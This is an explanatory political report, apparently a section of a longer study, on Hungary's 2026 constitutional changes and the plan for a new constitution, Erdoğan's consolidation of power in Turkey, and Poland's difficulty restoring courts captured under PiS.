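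The amendment also restored a retirement age of 70 for constitutional judges, which removed four of the fifteen on 1 September, including the court's president, Péter Polt. As prosecutor general from 2010 to 2025, Polt had never prosecuted anyone in Orbán's circle. Judges will now serve nine years instead of twelve and choose their own president. The court has also regained its full power to review laws on tax and public spending.

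Other provisions reduced the number of subjects that need a two-thirds vote and created an office to recover stolen public assets. They also gave judges more say in choosing the heads of the Kúria and the courts' administration. According to CMS's *Hungary’s parliament passes amendment of the constitution*, anyone who has sat in parliament for twelve years or won election to it three times may not stand again. The limit applies from the next election and counts past service.

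### Restoring the rule of law or repeating Orbán's methods?

Scheppele defends the removals in an interview with Gultasli, *Prof. Scheppele’s Three Priorities for Hungary*, saying that Orbán's laws left no ordinary way to remove his appointees. A 2025 change had closed parliament's only route to impeaching the president without the packed Constitutional Court, and only constitutional judges could remove other constitutional judges. She argues that Magyar might have to "break the law to make the law". If the old government's appointees can stop a newly elected one from governing, following every inherited rule may preserve the old regime.

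She also points out that several of the changes limit Tisza's own power. The Constitutional Court can now strike down Tisza's budgets, and a future government will be able to reverse more of its policies with an ordinary majority. Orbán had restricted the court's power to review budgets and made more policies reversible only by a supermajority.

Two human rights groups, the Hungarian Helsinki Committee and Human Rights Watch, share the goal, but according to Gizińska they criticised ending one person's fixed term through a special constitutional clause. They warned that any later majority could do the same, and wanted such officials held to account through existing procedures. This objection is weaker where Orbán had disabled those procedures, as Scheppele says he did for the presidency.

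Fazekas, Kádár and Novoszádek (2026), in *Temporary fixes and long-term commitments*, take a middle position. They work for the Helsinki Committee and think that Sulyok's failures could justify his removal. But the government offered little explanation beyond an "extraordinary authorisation by the voters", and the five days for comment were far too short. They would have ended the term of every Constitutional Court judge whom one party had chosen alone, and given the opposition a real part in choosing successors. The amendment instead left eleven judges from the Fidesz era in place, and Tisza can fill the four vacancies without the opposition's agreement, just as Fidesz once could.

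They are also worried about a plan to let judges vote on removing the head of the Kúria. Government statements suggest that removal would need the support of two-thirds of the judges voting, so he would stay in office even if 60 percent of them voted to remove him.

The limit on members of parliament is the hardest measure to defend as an urgent repair. It bars 22 of Fidesz's 52 deputies from the next election, while Tisza, a new party, loses far fewer people. Scheppele sees it as another limit on power but concedes that it also excludes former dissidents who could still be useful. Human Rights Watch's *Hungary rushed constitutional changes undermine rule of law* (2026) notes that the Venice Commission, the Council of Europe's advisory body on constitutions, has advised against such limits.

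Tisza left some urgent repairs undone. In April 2025, Fidesz amended the constitution to let the state suspend some people's citizenship and let the police ban Pride marches, according to Telex's *Viktor Orban would never be able to serve as prime minister again* (2026). Fazekas and her colleagues criticise Tisza for leaving provisions like these in force.

The treatment of the media raises a similar problem. Magyar's government replaced the management of the public broadcaster and took its news off the air for several days, showing an apology for years of propaganda instead. It also plans to stop state advertising in the pro-Fidesz foundation's outlets. Orbán began his media takeover by withdrawing advertising from critics. Whether Magyar's approach is fairer will depend on whether his government adopts neutral rules for public funding that also protect outlets hostile to Tisza.

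The July amendment was formally legal. Parliament passed it by the required majority and the president signed it, so Magyar did not need to break the law in the way Scheppele had expected. No independent court approved it, but Orbán had barred the Constitutional Court from reviewing the content of amendments. He had also made the constitution so easy for two-thirds of parliament to change that his appointees had little protection against a rival who won that majority.

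The critics' warning about precedent is a practical one because all five elections since 2010 have given one party a two-thirds majority. The next party to win one could cite 2026 as a precedent for removing a president or shortening judges' terms. So far, though, Magyar's changes differ from Orbán's more in content than in method. Most of them weaken the governing party's hold on the state or leave it unchanged, and the limit on deputies is the clearest exception.

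### Drafting a new constitution

Tisza could adopt a new constitution with its own votes, but Magyar has promised a slower process that ends in a referendum. In September he hoped to have a body to supervise the process in place by the end of the month (Ancsy, 2026, *Magyar Péter bízik az alkotmányozást felügyelő testület szeptemberi létrejöttében*). The government did not publish the bill to create that body until early December.

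The body would have forty members. Molnár (2026), in *Már lehet véleményezni az alkotmányozási folyamatról szóló jogszabályt*, reports that the governing party would nominate ten, the opposition parties in parliament six and parties outside parliament four. Civil society groups concerned with the rule of law would nominate seven, and law faculties and research institutes ten. The bar association, the National Judicial Council and the prosecutor general would name one each. The public can comment on the bill until 15 January 2027, far longer than the five days in June. Magyar expects the drafting to take about a year.

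The governing party would have only a quarter of the body's members, but the body could not decide anything, and the government would write the final text. According to *Így készül az új alkotmány* (Gábor, 2026), the political scientist Gábor Török sees real self-restraint in the proposal but also notes this limit. Voters could reject the document in a referendum, but only as a whole.

Magyar has said that the laws on elections and party finance must change too, and that the next election will take place under the new rules. Tisza stood at 68 percent in a July poll by the firm Medián. With support anywhere near that level, the present system would almost certainly give it another two-thirds majority, so it would win fewer seats under a more proportional one.

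## How did Erdoğan move from winning elections to controlling the state?

Recep Tayyip Erdoğan used election victories to gain control of the army and the courts. After a failed coup in 2016, he used emergency powers to dismiss more than 100,000 public employees. The courts later acted against the people most likely to beat him in an election. Erdoğan has led Turkey for over 23 years. Elections still matter there, though they are becoming less fair. The main opposition party won more votes than his in the local elections of 2024, but its best-known politician has been in jail since March 2025.

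| Date | Step | What it mainly rested on |
|---|---|---|
| 2002 | Erdoğan's party wins parliament | Votes, magnified by an electoral threshold |
| 2007–12 | The army loses its political role | Votes, then criminal trials |
| 2010 | New rules for appointing judges | A referendum |
| 2015 | The party loses its majority and regains it | Votes, the second time amid renewed fighting |
| 2016–18 | Purge of the state | Emergency decrees and mass arrests |
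| 2017 | Executive presidency | A referendum under emergency rule |
| 2019 | Annulment of the Istanbul election | The electoral board, until voters overruled it |
| 2025 | Jailing of Istanbul's mayor | Prosecutors, courts and police |
| 2026 | Removal of the opposition's leaders | A court, then police force |

### A third of the vote and two-thirds of the seats

Erdoğan's Justice and Development Party (AKP), which had roots in political Islam, won its first national election in November 2002 with 34 percent of the vote. It took 363 of the 550 seats because parties needed 10 percent of the national vote to enter parliament, and only one other party, the secular Republican People's Party (CHP), reached that threshold. About 45 percent of voters had backed parties that won no seats. The generals who seized power in 1980 had introduced the threshold to keep small parties out.

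Erdoğan himself could not stand for election, because a court had convicted him in 1998 of inciting religious hatred by reciting a poem at a rally. The new parliament amended the constitution with the CHP's help, and he became prime minister in March 2003.

Erdoğan faced powerful unelected opponents. The army had forced out four governments since 1960, and the Constitutional Court had closed the AKP's Islamist predecessors. In April 2007, when the AKP nominated Abdullah Gül for president, the general staff posted a warning on its website. Days later the Constitutional Court ruled that parliament could not elect a president unless 367 deputies were present, a rule nobody had applied to earlier presidents. The opposition blocked the vote by staying away. Erdoğan called an early election and won 47 percent of the vote, and the new parliament elected Gül. The next year, six of the court's eleven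 judges voted to close the AKP, one fewer than needed.

Prosecutors then charged the officers, and in 2012 a court convicted more than 300 of them over an alleged 2003 coup plan known as Sledgehammer. Many of the police and prosecutors who built such cases were followers of Fethullah Gülen, a Muslim preacher in the United States who was then Erdoğan's ally. Some of the evidence was forged. Files dated 2003 contained traces of software released in 2007, and another court acquitted the officers in 2015. Ending the army's veto over elected governments was a democratic gain, but it came partly through a misuse of the courts, and Erdoğan's government supported the prosecutions at the time.

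### The 2010 referendum

On 12 September 2010, thirty years to the day after the 1980 coup, Turks voted on 26 constitutional amendments with a single yes or no. Several popular amendments allowed prosecutors to charge the leaders of that coup, gave civil servants the right to collective bargaining and let citizens take complaints to the Constitutional Court. Others enlarged that court from 11 members to 17, and the council that appoints and disciplines ordinary judges from 7 to 22.

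The government argued that a small circle of senior judges had been choosing one another and ruling against elected politicians. This was partly true, and the European Commission called the package of constitutional amendments a step in the right direction. But voters who wanted to put the generals on trial also had to accept the new judicial appointments. Some liberals campaigned under the slogan "not enough, but yes", while other opponents of the AKP saw a plan to capture the courts. Their disagreement was an early case of regime uncertainty. The package passed with 58 percent of the vote.

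A month later, candidates favoured by the justice ministry swept the council seats that ordinary judges and prosecutors elect. Many of the winners were close to Gülen, so the referendum gave the courts to an alliance that Erdoğan only partly controlled.

### Protests, a broken alliance and a repeat election

In May 2013 police attacked a small camp of people trying to save Gezi Park in central Istanbul from redevelopment. Protests spread across the country, and at least eight people died. Erdoğan called the protesters looters and told them the way to change a government was through the ballot box.

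The alliance with Gülen's followers collapsed that December, when prosecutors had the sons of three ministers arrested in a bribery case. Erdoğan called the case a judicial coup. His government reassigned thousands of police officers, and in February 2014 parliament gave the justice minister more control over the judicial council. The Constitutional Court annulled parts of that law in April, but the minister had already replaced the council's staff, and new prosecutors dropped the bribery case. Gülen's network may well have had political motives, as Erdoğan claimed, but that did not make the allegations false. No Turkish court tried the allegations, but the gold trader at the centre of the case, Reza Zarrab, testified at a trial in New York in 2017 that he had bribed a Turkish minister and the head of a state bank.

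Erdoğan won Turkey's first direct presidential election in August 2014 with 52 percent of the vote. The presidency was still meant to be neutral and mostly ceremonial, but he kept directing the government. He wanted a stronger presidency, but in the June 2015 election the AKP fell to 41 percent and lost its majority. The 10 percent threshold had helped the AKP before, but the pro-Kurdish HDP now cleared it for the first time and took 80 seats, many of which would otherwise have gone to the AKP.

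After coalition talks failed, Erdoğan called another election for 1 November. By then a ceasefire with the Kurdish insurgents of the PKK had broken down, and suicide bombers had killed about a hundred people at a peace rally in Ankara. The AKP campaigned on security and stability and won 49.5 percent of the vote and a clear majority of seats. Critics accuse Erdoğan of reviving the war to win back nationalist voters. But the PKK was also killing soldiers and police, so the election result alone doesn't show who wanted the fighting.

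### The coup attempt and the purge

On the night of 15 July 2016, part of the army attempted a coup, sending tanks into the streets and bombing parliament. Most commanders stayed loyal, crowds came out to block the soldiers, and the coup failed by morning. About 250 people died resisting it. The government blamed Gülen, who denied involvement. Five days after the coup attempt, the government declared a state of emergency, which lasted two years.

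The government used emergency decrees to dismiss more than 125,000 public employees without individual hearings, many of them named in lists attached to the decrees, and to close more than a hundred media outlets. The judicial council removed about 4,000 judges and prosecutors, and police arrested two members of the Constitutional Court. In October 2016 the court ruled that it had no power to review emergency decrees.

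The government defended the purge by saying that a secret network had infiltrated the state and tried to overthrow it by force. That would be good reason to arrest plotters and suspend officers, but it does not explain why the purge reached left-wing academics and Kurdish teachers who had nothing to do with Gülen, or how the authorities could identify some 2,700 suspect judges within a day. In November 2016 police also arrested the leaders of the HDP. Parliament had lifted its members' immunity from prosecution that May, with some CHP deputies voting in favour.

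This step relied on force more openly than any of the others. It also changed who ran elections, because judges chair Turkey's election boards. According to OSCE/ODIHR's *Limited Referendum Observation Mission Final Report*, the dismissals led to the replacement of three members of the national board and 221 chairs of lower boards before the April 2017 referendum.

### The executive presidency

The AKP could not call that referendum alone. Devlet Bahçeli, leader of the far-right Nationalist Movement Party (MHP), had opposed a presidential system but changed his mind after the coup attempt. In January 2017 the amendments won 339 votes in parliament, nine more than needed to call a referendum.

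| Matter | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Ministers | The prime minister chose them, and parliament could vote them out | The president appoints and dismisses them, and there is no prime minister |
| Decrees | The cabinet normally needed an authorising law | The president can issue decrees on executive matters that no statute already regulates |
| Budget | The cabinet proposed it | The president proposes it, and last year's budget continues if parliament refuses |
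| Early elections | Parliament called them, or the president if no government could be formed | The president can call them at any time, and parliament can with three-fifths of its members |
| Party ties | The president had to leave his party | The president can lead a party |
| Judicial council | 22 members, most chosen by other judges and prosecutors | 13 members: the president names four and parliament seven, and the justice minister and a deputy hold the other two seats |

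The government said that the new system would end weak coalitions and remove the conflict between an elected president and an elected prime minister. That conflict was a real flaw in the old constitution after 2014. Presidential systems are common in democracies, but the Venice Commission, the Council of Europe's constitutional advisory body, objected to this one because it lacked the usual restraints. The Commission's *Proposed constitutional amendments “dangerous step backwards” for democracy* warned of a "personal regime" that could degenerate into authoritarian rule. In its *Opinion on the Amendments to the Constitution* (2017), the Commission also doubted that a party politician could represent the unity of the nation, as the constitution still required the president to do.

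The referendum campaign took place under emergency rule, and OSCE (2017) observers found that the two sides did not have equal opportunities. Yes won with 51.4 percent of the vote, though Ankara, Istanbul and Izmir all voted no, as Proto Thema's *International monitors deliver scathing verdict on Turkish referendum* (2017) reported.

### The unstamped ballots

Turkish law invalidated ballots that lacked an official stamp, to prevent people from slipping in extra ones. After the polls opened, the national electoral board announced that it would accept unstamped ballots unless someone proved them fraudulent. The observers, whose statement the newspaper Agos printed, found that the decision removed an important safeguard and contradicted the law.

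According to the news site soL, the board's chairman, Sadi Güven, replied that officials had forgotten to stamp some papers and that the board had received complaints, including one from the AKP. In Hürriyet Daily News' *Ballots and envelopes are valid*, he added that the board had made such exceptions before, that it had decided before results were entered into the system, and that AKP and CHP representatives had signed the records at almost every polling station.

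A rule against ballot-stuffing is of little use if the board waives it during the vote, even though it is reasonable not to punish voters for an official's mistake. Yes led by about 1.25 million votes when Güven declared the result. A volunteer group, Vote and Beyond, compared 94 percent of the polling station records with the official figures and found discrepancies affecting about 100,000 votes, according to Bianet's *‘Vote and Beyond’ Election Monitoring Organization Releases Report on Referendum*. Miscounting on that scale could not have changed the outcome, but the comparison could not detect false ballots that officials had counted correctly, and the board did not publish how many ballots lacked a stamp. Nobody has shown that fraud decided the referendum, but the board's decision made that possibility much harder to rule out.

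### Opposition victories after 2017

Erdoğan won the presidency again in 2018 with just under 53 percent, but the AKP lost its parliamentary majority and has depended on the MHP ever since.

In March 2019 the CHP's Ekrem İmamoğlu won Istanbul, where Erdoğan had started his career as mayor, by fewer than 14,000 votes. The electoral board annulled the result because some polling station officials were not civil servants, as the law required them to be. It annulled only the mayoral vote, although voters had put their ballots for other local offices in the same envelopes, in front of the same officials. İmamoğlu won the rerun in June by about 800,000 votes, and Erdoğan accepted his defeat. But the interior ministry removed most of the 65 mayors elected that spring from the pro-Kurdish HDP, citing terrorism charges, and replaced them with its own appointees.

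The 2023 presidential election took place during high inflation, three months after earthquakes killed more than 50,000 people. İmamoğlu might have run, but in December 2022 a court had sentenced him to prison and a political ban for calling officials fools after they annulled the 2019 vote. The CHP's leader, Kemal Kılıçdaroğlu, ran as the candidate of a six-party alliance and lost the run-off with 48 percent to Erdoğan's 52. According to an opposition member of the broadcasting regulator, the state news channel gave Erdoğan about 32 hours of coverage and Kılıçdaroğlu 32 minutes in the month before the first round.

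That November, delegates at a CHP congress replaced Kılıçdaroğlu with Özgür Özel, whom İmamoğlu supported. In the local elections of March 2024, the CHP won 37.8 percent of the vote and the AKP 35.5 percent (Human Rights Watch, 2026). It was the first time in 22 years that the AKP had not won the most votes.

### The arrest of Ekrem İmamoğlu

İmamoğlu applied to be the CHP's presidential candidate on 21 February 2025. The next day prosecutors opened an investigation into whether his university diploma was forged. According to Samanyolu Haber's *İmamoğlu'nun 35 yıllık diploması 641 günde nasıl iptal edildi?* (2026), Istanbul University annulled the diploma on 18 March, police detained him in a corruption investigation on 19 March, and a court jailed him on 23 March, the day the CHP chose him as its candidate.

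The constitution requires a president to have completed higher education. İmamoğlu had transferred to Istanbul University from a university in northern Cyprus in 1990. Istanbul University and the courts argued that the university had broken the rules that year by raising the number of places for transfer students from 10 to 48, and that it could correct such an obvious error at any time. His lawyers answered that the 1990 rules did not require a transfer student's first university to be officially recognized, a condition that appeared only in 2010.

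The university withdrew 27 other people's diplomas for the same reason, so it appeared to be applying a general rule. But it acted 35 years after İmamoğlu's transfer and within a month of his application to run. The case fits Levitsky and Way's idea of legal repression well, even if the university was right about the paperwork.

İmamoğlu also went on trial in March 2026 with more than 400 other defendants, accused of corruption in Istanbul's city government. He denies the charges. By May 2026, the authorities had suspended and arrested more than thirty mayors in a crackdown on CHP-run cities, according to Bianet's *Court removes leadership of Turkey's main opposition party*. The government presents these cases as ordinary anti-corruption work by independent courts. Akın Gürlek, the prosecutor who led the Istanbul investigations, became Erdoğan's justice minister in February 2026.

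### A court changes the opposition's leaders

The case against the CHP's leadership began when some current and former party members complained that Özel's side had bought delegates' votes at the 2023 congress. Erdoğan repeated the suspicion in speeches from October 2024, and prosecutors opened an investigation the following February. In October 2025 a civil court in Ankara dismissed the case, because newer congresses had re-elected Özel and made the dispute moot.

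On 21 May 2026 an appeal court reversed this, declaring the 2023 congress void, annulling the later ones and putting Kılıçdaroğlu back in charge. Human Rights Watch says the court cited no evidence for its decision. Gürlek defended the ruling as "consolidating our citizens' trust in democracy." The government can fairly point out that the complaints came from CHP members and that Kılıçdaroğlu welcomed the ruling. But vote-buying in 2023, if it happened, would not explain why the party kept re-electing Özel. On his first day back, Kılıçdaroğlu dismissed the lawyers who had appealed against the ruling, and their replacements asked to withdraw the appeal.

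Özel refused to leave the party's headquarters in Ankara, and supporters barricaded themselves inside with him. Krzyżanowska (2026) reports in *Hostile takeover* that police cleared the building by force on 24 May. She thinks the government wanted a paralysed CHP that it could control. On the day of the ruling, Erdoğan also ordered the closure of Bilgi University, a private institution in Istanbul, but he reversed the order three days later without explanation.

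Özel then left the party. On 24 July he founded the New Party (Yeni Parti) and took 90 deputies with him, leaving the CHP with 44 seats, according to Bianet's *Turkey’s main opposition party officially splits as Özel declares New Party* (2026). The New Party is now the largest opposition group in parliament. Its first convention re-elected him unopposed as leader on 15 November.

### Is İmamoğlu's ban final?

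On 18 November 2026 a criminal court sentenced İmamoğlu and eight others to two years and one month in prison over the 2023 congress and banned them from politics. All nine denied offering inducements to delegates. The ban takes effect only if a regional appeal court upholds it, in which case İmamoğlu could not stand in 2028, according to Samanyolu Haber's *İmamoğlu için 'siyasi yasak kararı' ne anlama geliyor?* (2026). He could not make his closing defence because the court had not arranged a video link to the prison. The judge said his lawyers had not applied for one. The court acquitted three defendants, including the mayor of Izmir, who had switched to the AKP. His acquittal looks suspicious, though the other two may have been acquitted on the same legal grounds.

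İmamoğlu is also appealing against bans from 2022 and 2025, according to Al-Monitor's *Turkish court hands new sentence and political ban to jailed Istanbul mayor* (2026). The annulment of his diploma is a more immediate obstacle. The highest administrative court has upheld it, and only the Constitutional Court can still help him, though he has little reason to expect it to. On 26 November that court ruled by 14 votes to 1 that his long detention had not violated his rights, according to Bianet's *High courts uphold İmamoğlu’s diploma annulment, find no rights violation in detention* (2026).

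### The polls and the next election

Most polls in October and November 2026 put the AKP ahead of the New Party. *Is This Turkey's New Political Map?* (The Levant Files, 2026) collects several of them. *Kamuoyu araştırmasına göre AKP yükseldi, Yeni Parti geriledi* (Bianet, 2026) reports the MetroPOLL figures, and *Yeni Seçim Anketinde AK Parti İlk Sırada, Yeni Parti İkinci* (Kalaycı, 2026) reports Özdemir's, which are the most recent.

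| Pollster | Fieldwork in 2026 | AKP | New Party |
|---|---|---|---|
| MetroPOLL | October | 31.9% | 25.0% |
| Gündemar | 28–31 October | 28.2% | 30.3% |
| Ank-Ar | 26 October–3 November | 30.0% | 28.4% |
| MAK | 1–8 November | 27.5% | 21.0% |
| ASAL | 8–15 November | 29.7% | 25.4% |
| Özdemir | 23–28 November | 29.0% | 22.7% |

The court ruling did not win Erdoğan the CHP's voters. In Gündemar's polls, the AKP has stayed at about 28 to 31 percent for over a year, and nearly all of the CHP's support moved to the New Party within weeks. The New Party has since lost some of that support. MetroPOLL put it at 39.2 percent in July and 14 points lower in October. About a fifth of Özdemir's respondents were undecided.

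Erdoğan also welcomed nine mayors and acting mayors from opposition parties into the AKP in November, according to Yeni Özgür Politika's *İmamoğlu’na çifte engel*.

The AKP and MHP together poll between 34 and 39 percent, well short of the majority a presidential candidate needs. Erdoğan also faces a term limit. The electoral board let him run in 2023, reasoning that his first term, which began in 2014, did not count under the new system. He could stand once more if parliament called an early election before his present term ends in 2028. Calling one requires the votes of 360 of the 600 deputies, and the AKP and MHP together won 318 seats in 2023. The pro-Kurdish party, now called DEM, won 61 and could supply the missing votes.

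## Why has Poland found it hard to restore captured institutions?

Poland's voters removed Law and Justice (PiS) from government in October 2023, but the coalition that replaced it has always lacked the votes to override a presidential veto, and both presidents since then have been PiS allies. PiS had also changed how Poland appoints judges. About a quarter of the country's judges now hold posts they received through a council that Polish and European courts have found not to be independent. The constitution does not let parliament simply dismiss judges, but keeping them all would leave Poland in breach of European rulings. At the end of November 2026, President Karol Nawrocki vetoed the government's main plan to solve this problem.

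### Capturing courts without a constitutional majority

PiS won 235 of the 460 seats in the Sejm, the lower house of parliament, in October 2015. This was short of the two-thirds needed to amend the constitution, so PiS had to work through ordinary laws, which the Constitutional Tribunal could strike down. PiS therefore set out to capture the Tribunal first.

The outgoing parliament, led by Civic Platform, had given PiS an opening that October by electing five judges to the fifteen-member Tribunal, although two of the seats would not fall vacant until December, after the new parliament had met. Euronews' *Poland crisis explained* (2026) traces today's conflict to these five appointments. President Andrzej Duda, a PiS ally, refused to swear in any of the five. The new Sejm elected five judges of its own, and Duda swore in four of them overnight, hours before the Tribunal ruled on the dispute.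 The Tribunal found that the old parliament had lawfully filled three of the seats, which meant PiS was entitled to fill only two of the five it had taken.

PiS then passed a law that made it much harder for the Tribunal to decide cases, and in March 2016 the Tribunal struck the law down. The Tribunal's judgments take effect when the government publishes them, but the government refused to publish this one. It argued that the judgment was invalid because the judges had ignored the procedure they were reviewing. When the Tribunal president's term ended that December, his successor let the three disputed judges hear cases.

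The next target was the National Council of the Judiciary (KRS), which nominates candidates for every judicial appointment and promotion. Judges used to elect 15 of its 25 members. A law that took effect in 2018 gave this power to the Sejm and ended the terms of all 15 sitting members (Szwed 2024, *Restoring the Integrity of Judicial Appointments*). Politicians already controlled other seats, so PiS and its allies could now fill 23 of the 25. The constitution says that the 15 must be judges but does not say who elects them, so PiS could argue that the text allowed the change. The Tribunal accepted the change, with one unlawfully appointed judge on the panel.

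PiS also created two new chambers in the Supreme Court and staffed them through the remade council. The Disciplinary Chamber could suspend judges, and it suspended Paweł Juszczyszyn, who had asked to see which judges had endorsed the council's new members. The Chamber of Extraordinary Review and Public Affairs could reopen old judgments and also rules on whether national elections are valid. A law of December 2019 made it a disciplinary offence for judges to question one another's appointments.

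PiS took control of public media and the prosecution service within a few months. One law let the government appoint the managers of public television and radio, and a new media council with a PiS majority later took over that role. Another law merged the posts of justice minister and prosecutor general, so a politician could give orders in individual cases.

### An unaccountable judiciary?

PiS said it was correcting a judiciary that answered to nobody. Judges elected most of the council that selected new judges, so voters had no influence over the courts. Some senior judges had begun their careers under communism, and many Poles were unhappy with how slowly cases moved. PiS could also point out that its opponents had tried to fill two Tribunal seats they had no right to fill.

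These complaints had some basis, but the reforms did not address them well. Cases took longer on average when PiS left office than when it entered. Disciplinary officers pursued judges who questioned the reforms, which did not make judges more accountable to the public. PiS could also have let the council's members finish their terms before changing how Poland chose them. In *Grzęda v. Poland* (2022), the European Court of Human Rights found that Poland had violated the rights of a judge who lost his council seat when the 2018 law took effect, because it gave him no way to challenge the loss before a judge.

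### What PiS could not capture

In July 2017, after large protests in many cities, President Duda vetoed two of three judicial bills, those on the National Council of the Judiciary and the Supreme Court. The protests led to a delay and some changes, but he signed revised versions in December.

European courts forced a clearer retreat. In 2018 PiS lowered the retirement age for Supreme Court judges from 70 to 65, which would have removed more than a third of them. The Court of Justice of the European Union ordered Poland to suspend the measure, and parliament reinstated the judges within weeks. PiS resisted longer over the Disciplinary Chamber. The EU court imposed a fine of €1 million a day in October 2021, and the next year parliament replaced the chamber with a new one.

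Private media largely stayed independent, although the state oil company bought a large group of regional newspapers. In 2021 parliament passed a bill that would have forced the American owner of TVN, the main critical broadcaster, to sell its controlling stake. The United States objected, and President Duda vetoed the bill. The opposition also kept control of Warsaw and most other large cities, where voters elect mayors directly.

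In 2019 the opposition parties agreed not to run against each other in most of the Senate's 100 single-member districts, and PiS won only 48 seats. The Senate can only delay ordinary laws, but it must approve the ombudsman, who defends citizens' rights against the state. It rejected PiS's candidates until 2021, when both sides accepted the law professor Marcin Wiącek. He has since become an important critic of the present government's plans.

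### Starting where no new law was needed

Donald Tusk became prime minister in December 2023 with a coalition that held 248 seats, too few to override a presidential veto, which takes three-fifths of the votes cast, or 276 if every deputy votes. He therefore could not pass an ordinary law without President Andrzej Duda's signature. In Hungary, by contrast, Péter Magyar's two-thirds majority would later let him rewrite the constitution within weeks.

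His government therefore began with public media. Within a week, the culture minister dismissed the managers of public television, radio and the state news agency. Liberties' *Rule of Law Report 2026* (2026) notes that the government used the state's rights as owner under commercial law instead of amending the media legislation. PiS politicians occupied the television building, and the state news channel went off the air. When Duda vetoed a bill containing money for public media, the minister put the companies into liquidation and had liquidators run them.

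The legal case for letting a minister make these appointments was weak, because the law gave that power to PiS's media council. The government's best reply was that PiS had never complied with a 2016 Tribunal ruling that excluding the constitutional broadcasting regulator from the appointments was unlawful. But that ruling supported a role for the regulator, not for a minister.

The government replaced the head of the national prosecution service in January 2024 by declaring that his appointment two years earlier had been invalid. It has not undone PiS's merger of the posts of justice minister and prosecutor general, both of which Waldemar Żurek has held since July 2025.

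The courts were harder to restore because changing them required legislation. Duda sent bills on the council and the Tribunal to the Tribunal for review, which stopped them from taking effect. From March 2024 the government refused to publish the Tribunal's judgments, as PiS had done in 2016. The government argued that unlawful judges could not give valid rulings, but it also withheld rulings by panels without any disputed judges.

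Tusk's supporters hoped to elect a friendlier president in 2025, but their candidate, Warsaw's mayor Rafał Trzaskowski, lost to Nawrocki by 49.1 percent to 50.9. In February 2026 Nawrocki vetoed a bill to let judges elect the council's judicial members again. Notes from Poland reported that his own proposals would make questioning judges' status a crime punishable by prison. The Sejm's speaker said he would ask the Venice Commission to review Nawrocki's proposals, according to Polskie Radio's *Polish parliament to seek Venice Commission review of president's judiciary bill* (2026).

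### Are they judges?

The remade council nominated about 3,000 judges between 2018 and 2025, and they have issued hundreds of thousands of rulings. Some were trainees taking their first post, some were long-serving judges who won promotion, and some came from other legal professions.

In 2020 the Supreme Court, sitting with judges appointed before the changes, held that its own proceedings were invalid if they involved a judge whose appointment was flawed. For lower courts, it required assessing whether the flawed appointment had affected the judge's independence. In its 2023 *Wałęsa* judgment, the European Court of Human Rights told Poland to fix the whole system but accepted that the effects vary with the type of court. The EU's Court of Justice has likewise held that a flawed appointment does not by itself prove that a judge lacks independence.

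Under Article 180 of the constitution, a judge can be removed or involuntarily transferred only through a court judgment. Parliament therefore cannot remove the appointees by statute if they are judges, but Article 180 does not protect them if they never became judges. The *Urgent Interim Opinion on the Draft Act of Poland* (2025), from ODIHR, the human rights office of the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe, calls Polish law unclear on this point.

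#### Annul the appointments

Iustitia, the main judges' association, argued that the appointments had no legal effect. Under its plan, most appointees would return to their previous jobs, and new competitions would fill the vacancies. Most early-career judges would stay. Judges who had won promotion could keep working in the higher courts for two years, so that the courts would not lose too many judges at once.

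This would be quick and would treat judges who had boycotted the council more fairly. Some had given up promotions, and others had faced disciplinary proceedings for resisting PiS. But parliament would remove judges without a hearing. Wiącek, the ombudsman, objected to the automatic dismissal or transfer of around 1,500 people. According to Brussels Signal's *Poland's ombudsman slams PM Tusk government's rule of law bill* (2025), he thinks they would probably win in the European Court of Human Rights. Poland could then lose cases brought both by these judges and by litigants who had appeared before them.

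#### Review them individually

The Helsinki Foundation for Human Rights proposed that an independent council examine each appointment, confirm judges chosen without political influence and refer the rest to the Supreme Court. In 2024 the Venice Commission also called for individual assessment, with a right of appeal.

Individual review protects honest judges best, but it is slow. A body that decided ten cases a week would need almost five years to get through 2,500. The commission therefore allowed reviewers to group similar cases. Szwed, who works for the Helsinki Foundation, points out that very large groups would defeat the purpose of individual review, and that somebody has to decide which cases are similar. He also reads Article 180 as requiring a court to make each removal decision, not just hear appeals afterwards. Politics is another obstacle, because creating an independent council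 to do the reviewing would require the president's signature.

#### Accept them all

Nawrocki objects that the government wants to "divide judges into better and worse" and is attacking the president's constitutional power to appoint them. Accepting all the judges would avoid mass removals and keep past rulings secure, but it would also reward those who took part in PiS's system. The European Court of Human Rights has found that some of the Supreme Court's judges do not form a lawful tribunal, and if they stayed, litigants would keep winning cases against Poland.

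### The government's compromise

The bill that the government drafted in 2025 was closest to Iustitia's plan, but it treated different groups of judges differently.

| Group | What the 2025 draft would do |
|---|---|
| Newly trained judges in their first post | Confirm their appointments |
| Judges promoted or transferred after March 2018 | Return them to their old posts, but let them work in the higher court for two more years |
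| Existing judges promoted to the Supreme Court | Return them to their old posts without the two years |
| Others who first became judges through the remade council | End their appointments, but let them become court officials or return to their old profession |

ODIHR called this a "generally rather balanced response". It accepted that the Supreme Court appointments might justify removal by statute, but suggested that other judges receive individual decisions they could contest in court. It also worried that the two extra years would give promoted judges an advantage when they competed for the same posts again.

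The Venice Commission took a stricter view of the bill. The government withdrew its request for the commission's opinion, but the Council of Europe's parliamentary assembly asked for one instead. According to Polskie Radio's *Venice Commission formally adopts opinion on Poland's 'neo-judge' legislation* (2026), the commission supported the bill's aims but wanted most of the judges to stay in post until new competitions had finished. The courts would then have to approve the results.

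The rulings these judges have already made raise a separate problem. Someone who got divorced before one of them in 2020 may have since remarried, so cancelling every ruling would harm innocent people. The draft let people seek to reopen a case if they had objected to the judge at the original trial. ODIHR thought this might exclude too many people. The Venice Commission wanted applicants to show that the judge's involvement had affected the outcome. That requirement would protect settled cases, but would often be very hard to meet.

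### Breaking rules to restore them

Scheppele calls the Venice Commission's approach to Poland highly formalist. The commission objected to the government's first plans because they breached laws that it had itself told PiS not to pass. As with Hungary, she worries that obeying every inherited rule can protect the old regime. IACL-AIDC Blog's *Constitutional Repair in Poland* (2024) cites a related argument by the legal scholar Tom Daly that repairing a damaged constitution can almost never mean simply going back to the old system.

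ODIHR took the opposite side in its *Opinion on Two Bills of the Republic of Poland* (2024), on plans to reform the Tribunal. It praised the government's intentions but insisted that its methods stay within the constitution. Szwed, like Magyar's critics in Hungary, worries about the precedent European bodies would set by approving the removal of thousands of judges by statute. PiS or parties further to its right could win Poland's next election and use that precedent. The argument for breaking rules is strongest when an unlawful appointee is blocking the only legal remedy, and weaker against an elected president who uses his constitutional veto.

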